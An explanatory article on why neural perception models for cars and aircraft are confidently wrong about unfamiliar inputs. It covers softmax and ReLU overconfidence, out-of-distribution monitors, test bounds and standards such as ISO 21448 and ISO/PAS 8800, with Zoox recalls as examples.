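# Building safety into perception models so that they notice what they have never seen

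## What an unknown unknown is for a perception model

A perception model is a computer program, now almost always a neural network, that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into statements about the world, such as where a pedestrian is standing, where the runway starts or whether the lane ahead is free. Driverless cars rely on such models, and researchers are developing them to help aircraft land. A network learns its task from examples, and its developers can only supply examples of situations they thought of or happened to record. In other situations, the model's output may be wrong while its confidence score stays high. Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers both speak of "unknown unknowns" here, but they mean different things by the term, and the difference affects what a designer can do about them.

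A recall from the summer of 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether an unknown unknown has occurred. On 20 June an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, met heavy smoke hiding an active fire scene that nobody had yet closed off with cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox's notice to the US road-safety regulator, the vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed out with guidance from a remote employee, and first responders then put cones across two of the three through-lanes. Nobody was hurt. Quartz (2026) places the event in Las Vegas. Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before the recall, the top US auto safety official had complained of a "clear pattern"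 of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews.

The recall report describes a failure of the whole system, in which the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. The field for the cause is blank, as it was in the first version that NHTSA received on 8 July, and the report gives no figures for the network's output. Several explanations fit this description. The network may have labelled the smoke as open road with a high score, it may have produced a low score that a later step discarded, or it may have registered the smoke correctly while the planning software reacted too late. Only the first would be a confident error of perception. Zoox had also already considered smoke as a hazard, since the remedy, in the company's words, "enhances existing capability" to detect it.

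The report for an earlier Zoox recall gives more detail. After a collision in Las Vegas in April 2025, the company wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that at more than 40 mph its vehicle might make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car creeping out of a driveway would continue into its lane. The error was a confident one, but it concerned where an ordinary car would go next.

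### From pixels to a decision

A perception model might be a network that sorts camera images of road users into three classes, car, pedestrian and cyclist. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours enters as 150,528 numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights fixed during training, adds up the results and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. One of the last layers outputs a much shorter list, often a few hundred numbers, called the features of the image. Two photographs of different cyclists usually have similar features, even when their pixels have little in common.

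The final layer computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. For class k the logit is

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

where h is the list of features, wₖ a list of weights for that class and bₖ a constant. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax confidence is the largest of the softmax probabilities. If the logits are 5 for car, 2 for pedestrian and 1 for cyclist, the exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and the confidence in "car" is 148.4 divided by 158.5, or 0.94. The last step compares this confidence with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the component reports a car. It would have withheld the label if the confidence had been 0.6.

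Now suppose the image shows a deer on the road. The network has no class for deer, but its three outputs must still sum to one. If the logits are 1, −2 and −3, each four points lower than before, the confidence in "car" is again 0.94, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The common drop, which might have hinted that the image fits none of the classes well, cancels out. So a confidence of 0.94 means that one class scored much higher than the others on the list. Trained networks often produce such wide margins on unfamiliar inputs too, because of their training and the shape of the functions they compute.

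Driving systems need to know where things are as well as what they are, so they commonly use an object detector. The detector proposes boxes in the image, each with a class label and a confidence score, and keeps only the boxes that score above a threshold. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, computed a threshold of 0.695 for a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. Unless another part of the system keeps track of the discarded boxes, the planner receives a scene with nothing in those places and no indication that the detector had found something with a low score.

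### Errors with a high score

The machine-learning sense of the term goes back at least to *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost. *Beat the Machine* considers a firm that uses a classifier to keep advertisements off pages containing hate speech. Suppose one page in a thousand contains hate speech, and the classifier misclassifies 5% of hateful pages and 5% of harmless ones. Someone checking pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the classifier had passed as harmless, and would also find roughly 1,000 false alarms. The usual shortcut is to check the pages on which the classifier is least certain. This finds many near misses, but it steers the checker away from pages on which the classifier is certain and wrong.

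Attenberg and his colleagues therefore paid people to look for such pages. Workers earned a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the classifier, and the bonus was larger when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. For the hate-speech classifier, 27% of the submitted pages turned out to be errors, against 9% in a random sample spread evenly over the confidence scale. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were more than 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier had called the page harmless with 100% confidence. The comparison of error rates is weak evidence because, as Attenberg and colleagues point out, a checker could raise the conventional rate simply by sampling more low-confidence pages. The severe errors matter more, because sampling more low-confidence pages would find fewer of them.

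*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives an exact definition. For a class c on which false positives are harmful and a confidence threshold t, an unknown unknown is an input that the model assigns to c with confidence above t but that belongs to another class. A known unknown is an error the model makes with low confidence. The paper's example is a classifier of cats and dogs trained on images of black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes perfectly in these images, so the classifier may learn colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

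The model is likely to label all other white dogs as cats too. Lakkaraju and colleagues build on this by assuming that confident errors caused by a gap in the training data lie close together, so that finding one points to more. Their method groups the confidently labelled inputs by features and confidence, then asks a person for the true label of one input from each group. It uses the rest of a fixed labelling budget mostly on groups where errors have appeared, but also checks some groups it has sampled little. They acknowledge that no method will do better than blind search if the available features do not distinguish the white dogs from the cats. *Beat the Machine* supports the assumption, at least for text, because the errors its workers found seemed to form coherent areas rather than isolated oddities.

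Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* applies the same definition to image classifiers and describes why unknown unknowns are missed in practice. People check a photograph only when the model is unsure whether it shows a cat, so the model's confident mistakes go unchecked.

The definition is awkward to use on the road because it depends on both the confidence threshold and the true label. If the developers raise the threshold from 0.7 to 0.95, the deer at 0.94 changes from an unknown unknown to a known unknown, even though the deer and the network are the same. A moving car also doesn't have the true label, so a mechanism for catching confident errors as they happen has to use other information, preferably something other than the misleading score.

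### Hazards that nobody listed

A safety engineer asks whether anyone on the project had thought of the situation. The relevant standard for cars is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its first edition in June 2022. The standard covers hazards that arise without a broken part or a software fault, because a sensor or an algorithm is not good enough for the situation or because the specification has a gap. A "triggering condition" is the specific circumstance that activates such a weakness. In one of ISO's examples, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

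The standard sorts scenarios by two questions, whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers have to evaluate the risk of area 2 explicitly and reduce it. For area 3, they have to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. This is hard to do for scenarios that nobody can name, and the standard gives limited help. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, found that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur.

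Scenarios also move between areas of the grid. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes the intended route. Software generates obstacle layouts in a simulator, and a layout that makes the navigation software violate a safety boundary counts as a discovery in area 3. Engineers document the scenario, which moves it to area 2, and then work on the system until it belongs in area 1. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) distinguishes unknown scenarios that contain a new factor from those that combine familiar factors in a way nobody had considered, such as heavy rain, glare and a car that suddenly cuts in. A generator that arranges occlusions, clutter and narrow passages is suited to finding the second kind, but it is unlikely to produce a factor that its code does not represent.

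The grid and the machine-learning definition classify two of the standard's own examples differently. In the first, the emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. This hazard is known, if only because the standard lists it, so it belongs in area 2. But if the network labels the sign "vehicle" with a confidence of 0.97, the error is an unknown unknown under the definition used by Lakkaraju and colleagues. In the second, an uncommon road sign is missing from the specification. The scenario is unknown until someone notices the gap, and it belongs in area 3 if it leads to hazardous behaviour. But if the network withholds a label because its top score for the sign is 0.35, it has flagged the case as uncertain, and a machine-learning researcher would class it as a known unknown.

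In the hard case, an unknown unknown in the full sense, the model is confidently wrong about a kind of input that its developers did not anticipate. If the model signals low confidence, or if the hazard is already on the developers' list, the input counts as a known unknown. The developers' ignorance can also end before the model's. Since June 2026, every robotaxi company can add an uncordoned fire scene behind smoke to its list in an afternoon, but the weights of a deployed network don't change until its developers retrain it.

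### Changed appearance and new content

An input can be unfamiliar in two ways, which call for different remedies. In the first, called covariate shift, the scene contains the usual things but the image looks different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes this as a change in p(x), the distribution of the inputs, while p(y|x), the chance of each label given the input, stays the same. Its examples include a model trained on daytime images that now runs at night, a camera that has begun to blur, and rain or fog heavier than the designers expected. A dirty lens also causes covariate shift. A car seen through a smear of mud is still a car, and "car" is one of the network's labels, so better training data could teach the network to recognize it.

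In the second, which researchers call semantic shift, the content is new: an object from a class the network lacks, a known object with unfamiliar attributes, or familiar objects in an unusual relation to each other. The deer is an example, because none of the network's three classes fits it and the best the network can do is give no answer.

The two also differ in how easily a monitor can find them. Simple statistics of the whole image, such as its brightness, saturation and number of edges, will often reveal fog or a blurred lens. They are of little use for finding the deer, which changes only a small patch of an otherwise ordinary picture. Dario and colleagues note that a method has to interpret what the image contains to find it. Heavy smoke belongs to both kinds, because it degrades the view of everything behind it, as fog does, and is also a thing in the scene that should itself make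 a driver stop.

### Outside the design domain, the training data or the model's scope

Dario and colleagues sort threats to a perception model by the boundary that an input has crossed. The outermost boundary is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is specified to work. Their runway detector, for example, is designed for clear daylight and a fully visible runway, so fog is outside its domain, whereas a car's domain may well include some fog. The next boundary is the training distribution. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different data source than the training set, and Dario and colleagues use the term only for inputs inside the design domain.

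The third boundary is specific to each network. In a definition that follows earlier work by Guerin and colleagues, an input is out of model scope if a particular model fails on it, whether or not the input resembles the training data. Two networks trained on the same data will therefore have different scopes. Nobody can draw this boundary in advance, because that would require knowing the correct answer for every possible input.

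Their diagram places the training distribution inside the design domain, because safety authorities recommend collecting data to fit the domain. But only about 64% of the images in their initial runway training set met the specified conditions.

Traffic signs show the difference between an unfamiliar input and a wrong output. Hodge and her co-authors use the example of a sign detector for cars on the European market. A Chinese stop sign is outside its design domain, but it is a red octagon like the European one with different writing on it, so the network may well label it "stop" correctly. The network can also get a familiar input wrong. In the second example, the developers tuned the training settings for the best overall score, and the resulting network had not learned one European sign that appears in the training images. A monitor that checks only for unfamiliar inputs would reject the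 Chinese sign and accept the European one, misjudging the danger in both cases.

Researchers disagree about what to call the second case. Hodge and colleagues use a deliberately broad definition, under which the unlearned sign is out-of-distribution with respect to the model. Dario and colleagues call it an in-distribution error and assign it to a monitor of model scope. The narrower definition of out-of-distribution seems preferable because it keeps an input's origin separate from whether the network got it right.

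On this view, a true OOD monitor examines only the input, before the network has run. Most published "OOD detectors", including the plain softmax threshold, instead read the network's features or outputs. When such a detector raises an alarm, the image may be strange, or the network may have misread an ordinary one, and the score doesn't show which. Dario and colleagues reclassify all of these detectors as monitors of model scope and conclude that testers should judge them by whether the network's predictions were right.

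### AUROC and FPR95

Testers usually mix familiar images with unfamiliar ones, have the detector score how unfamiliar each image is, and summarise the results in two numbers.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of unfamiliar images the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better.

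Suppose the score is one minus the softmax confidence, and a test has 20 familiar and 5 unfamiliar images. Of the familiar images, 18 score below 0.10, one scores 0.20 and one scores 0.70. The unfamiliar images score 0.15, 0.30, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90. The unfamiliar image at 0.15 scores higher than 18 of the familiar images, those at 0.30 and 0.50 score higher than 19 each, and the last two score higher than all 20. The unfamiliar image therefore scores higher in 96 of the 100 possible pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar image, which gives an AUROC of 0.96. The lowest threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images (19 of the 20) is 0.20. It also accepts one of the five unfamiliar images, the one at 0.15, so FPR95 is 20%.

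Even with an AUROC of 0.96, one unfamiliar image in five gets through. Neither number depends on how often unfamiliar things turn up on a real road, or on whether the network labelled any of the 25 images correctly. The unfamiliar image at 0.15 could be the Chinese stop sign with the right label, in which case accepting it did no harm. One of the familiar images below 0.10 could be the European sign that the network never learned, and both measures would still count it as a success.

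## What it means to build safety into a learning component

Engineers use AUROC and FPR95 to evaluate a detector once the network exists. By then the developers have chosen the training images, the loss, the structure and the outputs, and these choices largely determine what information the detector can use. Building safety in means making these choices with dangerous errors in mind. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) makes this idea precise by defining safety in a way that engineers can compare directly with the quantity that training minimises.

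### Risk and epistemic uncertainty

Safety, in a definition taken from general engineering, is the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes severe enough to count as harm. A spam filter that loses a message produces an unwanted outcome, but one too minor to be a safety matter. Risk is the expected loss when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle remedy, and it extends to the probabilities themselves. Varshney and Alemzadeh treat risk and epistemic uncertainty separately, although some decision theorists hold that probability can express every kind of uncertainty.

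Ordinary training deals with risk. Let h be the network, x an image, y its correct label, L the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) and f the probability density of images and labels in the world. The risk of the network is

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

Nobody knows f, so developers minimise the average loss over m training examples instead:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) Σᵢ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

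This is empirical risk minimisation. If the examples come independently from f, the average approaches the true risk as m grows. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016), an earlier version of the argument, concludes that the method "captures the risk component of safety" but misses the uncertainty.

A perception model's training images may come from a different distribution than the images the car will encounter, and the developers may have no way to find out what that second distribution is. Even with the right distribution, rare regions of it may contain no training images, so the output there depends entirely on the network's inductive bias, the assumptions that come with the choice of model. A deployed system also encounters only a finite number of cases, so its actual losses can far exceed the average, even for the best possible network.

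Standard loss functions also give every example the same weight, regardless of the injuries an error could cause. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with risk as safety engineers define it, which is how often a situation occurs multiplied by how severe its consequences are.

Suppose 100,000 training images include 10 of a cyclist lying on the road after a fall. Network A labels these ten correctly and gets 1,000 other images wrong. Network B gets all ten wrong but only 985 others. The empirical risk is 1.000% for A and 0.995% for B, so B scores better. If the developers give each of the ten images a weight of 100, A's error total stays at 1,000 and B's rises to 1,985. Abrecht and colleagues note that showing the network the severe cases more often during training works in a similar way. But both remedies need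 images of the severe case, so they don't reduce the uncertainty if nobody has photographed a fallen cyclist.

### Four strategies from engineering

Varshney and Alemzadeh look for machine learning counterparts to four general safety strategies. The first, inherently safe design, removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as in building an airship without hydrogen. In machine learning, the hazard is a pattern that holds in the training data but not in the world. They propose removing it by using models that people can read and excluding input features that do not cause the outcome. Their example is a model that predicted which IBM employees would resign within six months. Because the developers had insisted on readable rules, they could see that a few of the predictive features reflected a pattern that would not continue, since it came from contracts requiring staff to stay for a fixed period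 after IBM bought their company.

A perception network has no such list of rules. Engineers can apply explanation tools to it after training, such as a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a label. Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that this is not inherently safe design, because the interpretation is "not the decision rule that is actually used". The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) mentions a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. If the system used a list of rules, an engineer could delete "snow means bear". A heat map may reveal the reliance on snow in the images that someone inspects, but the network will still use it.

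The claim seems right, but heat maps are still useful. The National Academies want engineers to use explanations to look for such shortcuts, and to alter the backgrounds of training images so that the network does not learn them. The change to the training data is then the built-in safety measure, and engineers use the heat map to discover that they need it. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept some loss of accuracy on ordinary tests in exchange for readable models, and they knew of no self-driving car with an inherently safe design in their sense.

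Safety reserves are the second strategy. A beam designed for 10 tonnes that holds 25 has a safety factor of 2.5 and a safety margin of 15 tonnes. For a learned model, let θ stand for whatever the developers do not know about the conditions of use. R(h, θ) is the risk of network h under θ, and R*(θ) is the lowest risk any model could achieve if θ were known. A robust method looks for the network that minimises the worst gap:

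min over h of max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

Suppose θ is either clear weather or fog, and the best achievable error rates are 1% and 6%. Network A has error rates of 1% and 14%, so its gaps are 0 and 8 percentage points. Network B has error rates of 3% and 8%, so both its gaps are 2 points, and the formula selects B. Subtracting R* matters because fog is hard for any model, and a network should not be penalized for errors that none could avoid. Another version of the formula, which corresponds to the safety factor, uses a ratio instead of a difference. It would select A, because A's worst ratio is 14/6, or 2.3, and B's is 3/1. So the choice between a factor and a margin can change which network a company deploys.

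Either version protects only against values of θ that somebody has written down. It can cover uncertainty about how common each class is, or about errors in the labels. The deer from the three-class example is not a value of θ, so the maximum does not include it. Reserves help with known unknowns, and with unknown unknowns only when they happen to resemble known ones.

The third strategy, safe fail, makes a system's failures harmless when they happen, as a fuse does. The counterpart in machine learning is the reject option, in which a model declines to give a prediction. Classifiers commonly use it near the decision boundary, the line between two classes, on the assumption that distance from the line indicates confidence. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that this distance is "fairly meaningless" in regions without training examples, where unknown unknowns are likely to lie.

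Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core function, such as audits, operator training and publishing data. In discussing surgical robots, Varshney and Alemzadeh also count simulated tests of rare hazards as procedural safeguards. Under their classification, checking a finished model is therefore a safeguard outside the design.

Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, reviewed about 300 papers and sorted the techniques under three headings: inherently safe design, enhancing performance and robustness, and run-time error detection. They treat procedural safeguards separately, as a matter of how people interact with the product. The two schemes place several techniques differently:

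| Technique | Varshney and Alemzadeh | Mohseni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model that people can read | Inherently safe design | Inherently safe design |
| Explanation of a trained network | Not inherently safe design | Inherently safe design |
| Training for a range of conditions | Safety reserves | Performance and robustness |
| Declining to predict when unsure | Safe fail | Run-time error detection |
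| Testing in simulated hazards | Procedural safeguards | Inherently safe design |

The second and last rows differ because the two papers mean different things by "inherently safe". Mohseni and colleagues use it for a model that is free of errors in its intended domain, or that someone can verify to be so, and they include explanations and tests as steps towards verification. But they concede that such verification remains an open problem for images, and that designers mostly use explanations to improve a network, not to support a safety assessment. Varshney and Alemzadeh's narrower use is better for a designer because it does not treat a heat map as equivalent to removing the hazard.

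### How much a test can show

Suppose a network passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p for which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about one failure in 1,000. To lower it to one in ten million, the developers need 30 million tests without a failure.

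The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the situations on the road, that the testers recognise every failure, and that the network does not change. Retraining produces a new network, so strictly speaking the count starts again at zero.

It is easy to overestimate how independent a model's errors are from one video frame to the next. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the example of a stop-sign detector for the British standards body BSI. One requirement is that the detector find the sign in 95% of frames once the car is within 80 metres. At 20 metres per second the car covers that distance in four seconds, and a camera taking 30 frames per second records 120 images. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the chance of missing ten given frames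 in a row would be about one in ten trillion. But the same network processes all 120 images, which show the same sign in the same light. A network that has never learned this kind of sign may miss it in all of them, so the 120 images are closer to one test than to 120 separate tests.

Another estimate addresses novelty directly. Suppose a test fleet has recorded N observations and sorted them into types, and N₁ of the types have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation belongs to a new type is

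P(new type) ≈ N₁/N

If one observation is removed at random from a collection of N, the chance that the rest contain no other of its type is N₁/N, where N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. This share estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. With 120 types seen once among 10,000 observations, the estimate is 1.2%. A car that made 100 such observations a day would at first meet about one new type daily.

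This estimate also assumes independent observations from an unchanging distribution, so it no longer holds when the fleet moves to another city. It depends on how finely people divide the types, since "animal" yields fewer single sightings than "deer", "boar" and "moose". Whoever sorts the observations also has to notice when something is new. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters. A detector trained before scooters arrived would generally label their riders as pedestrians, so a fleet that used it to sort observations would record no new type. The estimate also doesn't indicate what the next new type will be or whether it will be dangerous.

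Testing a novelty detector runs into the same difficulty. According to the National Academies, engineers usually withhold some known novelties from training, measure how many the detector finds, and extrapolate. This works if the known novelties are a representative sample of future ones, which nobody can test before deployment. Even a sound bound is only a frequency. It can't show that the network is wrong about the image in front of a moving car, so developers have to design in a signal that does.

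### Withholding combinations from training

Some tests examine how a design generalises, which is more informative than counting more successes. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes one for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera image. The network outputs the aircraft's sideways offset from the centre line and the angle of its nose. Suppose the training set includes aircraft far to the left and aircraft pointing sharply to the right, but never an aircraft doing both. The test checks whether the network can handle this new combination of familiar features.

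The test creates such gaps deliberately. Engineers first train the model on a random 80% of the data and measure its performance on the rest as a baseline. They then pick a random example and two of its features, remove every example that is close to it in both, train a new model on what remains, and test it on the removed examples. Valentin's code repeats this 20 times, and the design passes if performance on the removed examples stays above 90% of the baseline every time.

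This goes beyond an ordinary test set, which tends to contain the same combinations as the training set. However, engineers need labels for the features, which is feasible for offset and angle but much harder for everything that can appear on a city street. Every run trains a new network, so the result applies to the architecture and training method, not to the weights that will eventually be used in flight. Like a scenario generator, the test covers only factors that somebody has listed. It also measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a model that fails gives a warning. A version for unknown unknowns would also record the model's confidence on the withheld combinations and count a confident error as worse than an uncertain one.

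### What current guidance asks of the component

Safety standards for conventional software assume that engineers can trace behaviour back to written instructions. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from an aerospace, rail and car industry group, points out that data determine most of what a learned component does. Mohseni and colleagues cite an analysis of the automotive standards that found about 40% of software safety methods did not apply to machine learning at all. Newer guidance is meant to fill this gap.

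ISO 21448 is a full international standard, and its main requirements apply to the whole driving system. Developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. According to Abrecht and colleagues, they must also monitor vehicles in the field to check their estimate of that risk and to catch new risks as the world changes.

ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the network more directly. It appeared in 2024, according to a timeline by the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, and is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement within ISO than a full standard. Developers must justify their choice of AI technology, define measures in the architecture or the development process that reduce the risk from the component's errors, and argue that these measures are effective. They must also tell the vehicle's designers about any part of the input space in which the component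 falls short. In Hawkins's practical example, a step before the stop-sign detector may reject images that are too dark or too noisy, and a rejection can trigger a safe state of the vehicle. The three safety requirements he derives for the detector cover missed signs, false detections and position errors. None of them requires the detector to flag an unfamiliar kind of sign, and developers can only report shortcomings they have found.

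*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, version 1) is voluntary guidance on how to argue that a learned component is safe enough for its task. Its six stages run from setting the scope and safety requirements, through data, training and verification, to deployment. Developers gather evidence for the safety argument at each stage instead of leaving it to the end. This builds assurance into development, which is valuable, but it does not by itself build a warning signal into the model. A team could follow every stage and still produce a network that is confident about unfamiliar objects if its safety requirements never mention them.

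In its 2020 roadmap, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expected approval of systems that assist human crews by 2025 and fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035. Its first usable guidance, a 2021 concept paper, covered only "level 1" applications. According to Valentin, EASA's early documents rest on trustworthiness analysis, assurance of the learning process and its data, explainability, and measures against the remaining risk.

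In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) found no industry consensus on which methods suffice to evaluate a learned function in a safety-critical setting. In 2025, the National Academies judged that current learning components "fall short of safety-critical standards" because their statistical assumptions discount rare events.

### In the model, in a monitor or in the surrounding system

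The National Academies conclude that engineers must redesign the components themselves to maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout the conditions of use. The best argument for putting safety in the model is that no later step that works from the network's features can recover information the network has discarded. A classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its classes. If nothing in the training data made it represent antlers, its features for a deer may coincide with those for a cyclist, and a monitor that checks those features will detect nothing unusual.

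Perception needs a monitor because no amount of redesign will make it perfect, and something has to catch its confident errors while the car is moving. A separate monitor can use the raw image or another sensor, so it need not share the network's blind spots. Its developers can also improve it without changing a network that has already passed its tests. The National Academies accept this argument too, and recommend that every learned component have its own novelty detector to raise an alarm when an input is new and the component cannot process it reliably. However, such a detector is usually a learned component itself, with errors of its own.

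Researchers who look to the surrounding system point out that a perception error does not always cause an accident. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes an unfamiliar road sign for a different one. If both signs require a stop, the car still behaves correctly. Burton and Herd, citing AMLAS, stress that safety considerations are meaningful only within the wider system and its operating context. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues likewise argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes remain valid for autonomous systems but need additional methods where perception relies on machine learning. The system also has options that a network lacks. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it can slow down, turn up its headlights, move closer for a better view, or leave a wide margin.

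But a car takes such precautions only if something triggers them, and nothing does when the network classifies the road as open with a confidence of 0.94 and no other sensor contradicts it. Harm should be measured across the whole system, but the information needed to prevent it can be lost in the model, so the system view and the model view are each partly right. Since a feature-based monitor depends on the model, and the planner depends on both, training choices should be addressed first, even though they cannot be sufficient.

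Which design choices count as building in safety depends on the view. If safety has to be in the trained network, the training data, loss, network structure, training recipe and any scene-level outputs the network learns to produce all count, but a post-hoc detector does not. On the monitor view, a detector and its rejection rule also count if the developers specify and verify them together with the network. On the system view, a second sensor is part of the design just as a network layer is, and a new loss function that raises a detector's AUROC counts only if the detector's alarm changes how the car drives.

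## Why trained networks are confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs

Networks trained in the ordinary way tend to give unfamiliar objects high scores, even when the developers make no mistakes. Part of the cause is that the softmax output has no value meaning "none of these". The logits can also keep rising as an input moves away from the training data. In addition, training discards information that doesn't help separate the known classes.

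### No output for "none of these"

With K classes, the softmax confidence cannot fall below 1/K, which it reaches only when all the logits are equal. For the network trained on cars, pedestrians and cyclists, the minimum is about 0.33. A deer that produced three equal logits would get this score, but so would a blurred figure that could be any of the three road users. The output can show uncertainty among the three classes but not the possibility that the object belongs to none of them. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes the model as having "no way of communicating" that its training data contained nothing similar.

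Training also pushes the logits apart. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.06 at a probability of 0.94, 0.01 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. It never reaches zero, so the network can always lower it by widening the gap between the correct class's logit and the others. Every training image is labelled with a known class, so the network never sees an example whose correct answer is "none".

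Networks learn to lower their confidence where the known classes overlap. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) gives the example of a handwritten digit between a 1 and a 7. Statisticians call the uncertainty from such overlap aleatoric, and more training data will not remove it. A softmax layer can learn to represent it, but nothing in the layer itself lowers confidence on inputs far from the training data.

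Pearce and his co-authors also worked out where an unfamiliar image's features must lie for a softmax threshold to catch it. If the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, those features must lie closer to a boundary between classes than those of roughly 95% of the training images. An image whose features lie outside the familiar clusters can still be accepted. For example, an object beyond the "car" cluster, on the side away from the other classes, gets a higher score than most cars.

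### Confidence that rises with distance

Most of these networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, t) for an input t. For any given image, each unit either passes its value on or outputs zero. While this on-off pattern stays the same, the whole network only multiplies and adds, so its logits are

f(x) = Vx + a

where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a list of constants, the bias. The patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a.

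*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost every input x, there is a class k whose softmax confidence at αx tends to 1 as α grows without limit. The theorem assumes that V has no two identical rows in any region. This is a weak condition, since it only rules out two classes whose logits respond identically to every change in the input. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and the usual kinds of pooling.

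The proof multiplies x by a growing α, which moves the input along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and return, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually stay in one region. From there on, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the row of V for that class. As α grows, the gap between the logit of the class with the largest vₖ · x and each of the other logits increases at a constant rate.

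With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap g between the logits:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

A gap of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.62. If the input becomes ten times larger within the same region, and there is no bias term, the gap grows to 5 and the confidence rises to 0.993. A bias only slows this rise. If 0.4 of the original gap came from the bias and 0.1 from the input, a tenfold increase in the input gives a gap of 1.4 and a confidence of 0.80. A hundredfold increase gives a gap of 10.4 and a confidence above 0.9999.

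Engineers often correct overconfident scores by dividing all logits by a constant called the temperature. A temperature of 10 would reduce the gap of 5 to 0.5, but making the input ten times larger again would bring the gap back to 5. Hein and colleagues conclude that neither this correction nor a reject option based on the score can catch such inputs. They also proved the opposite result for radial basis function networks, an older type of classifier. Each logit in these networks is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from each training example. The terms approach zero far from all the examples, so the logits become nearly equal and the confidence approaches 1/K. The rising confidence therefore comes from the type of function the network computes, and a different structure can avoid it.

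Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because cameras have a maximum pixel value. To test how much protection this limit gives, they trained networks on four collections of small images and scaled up random noise until each network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for the network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images, depending on the network, still received a confidence above 95%.

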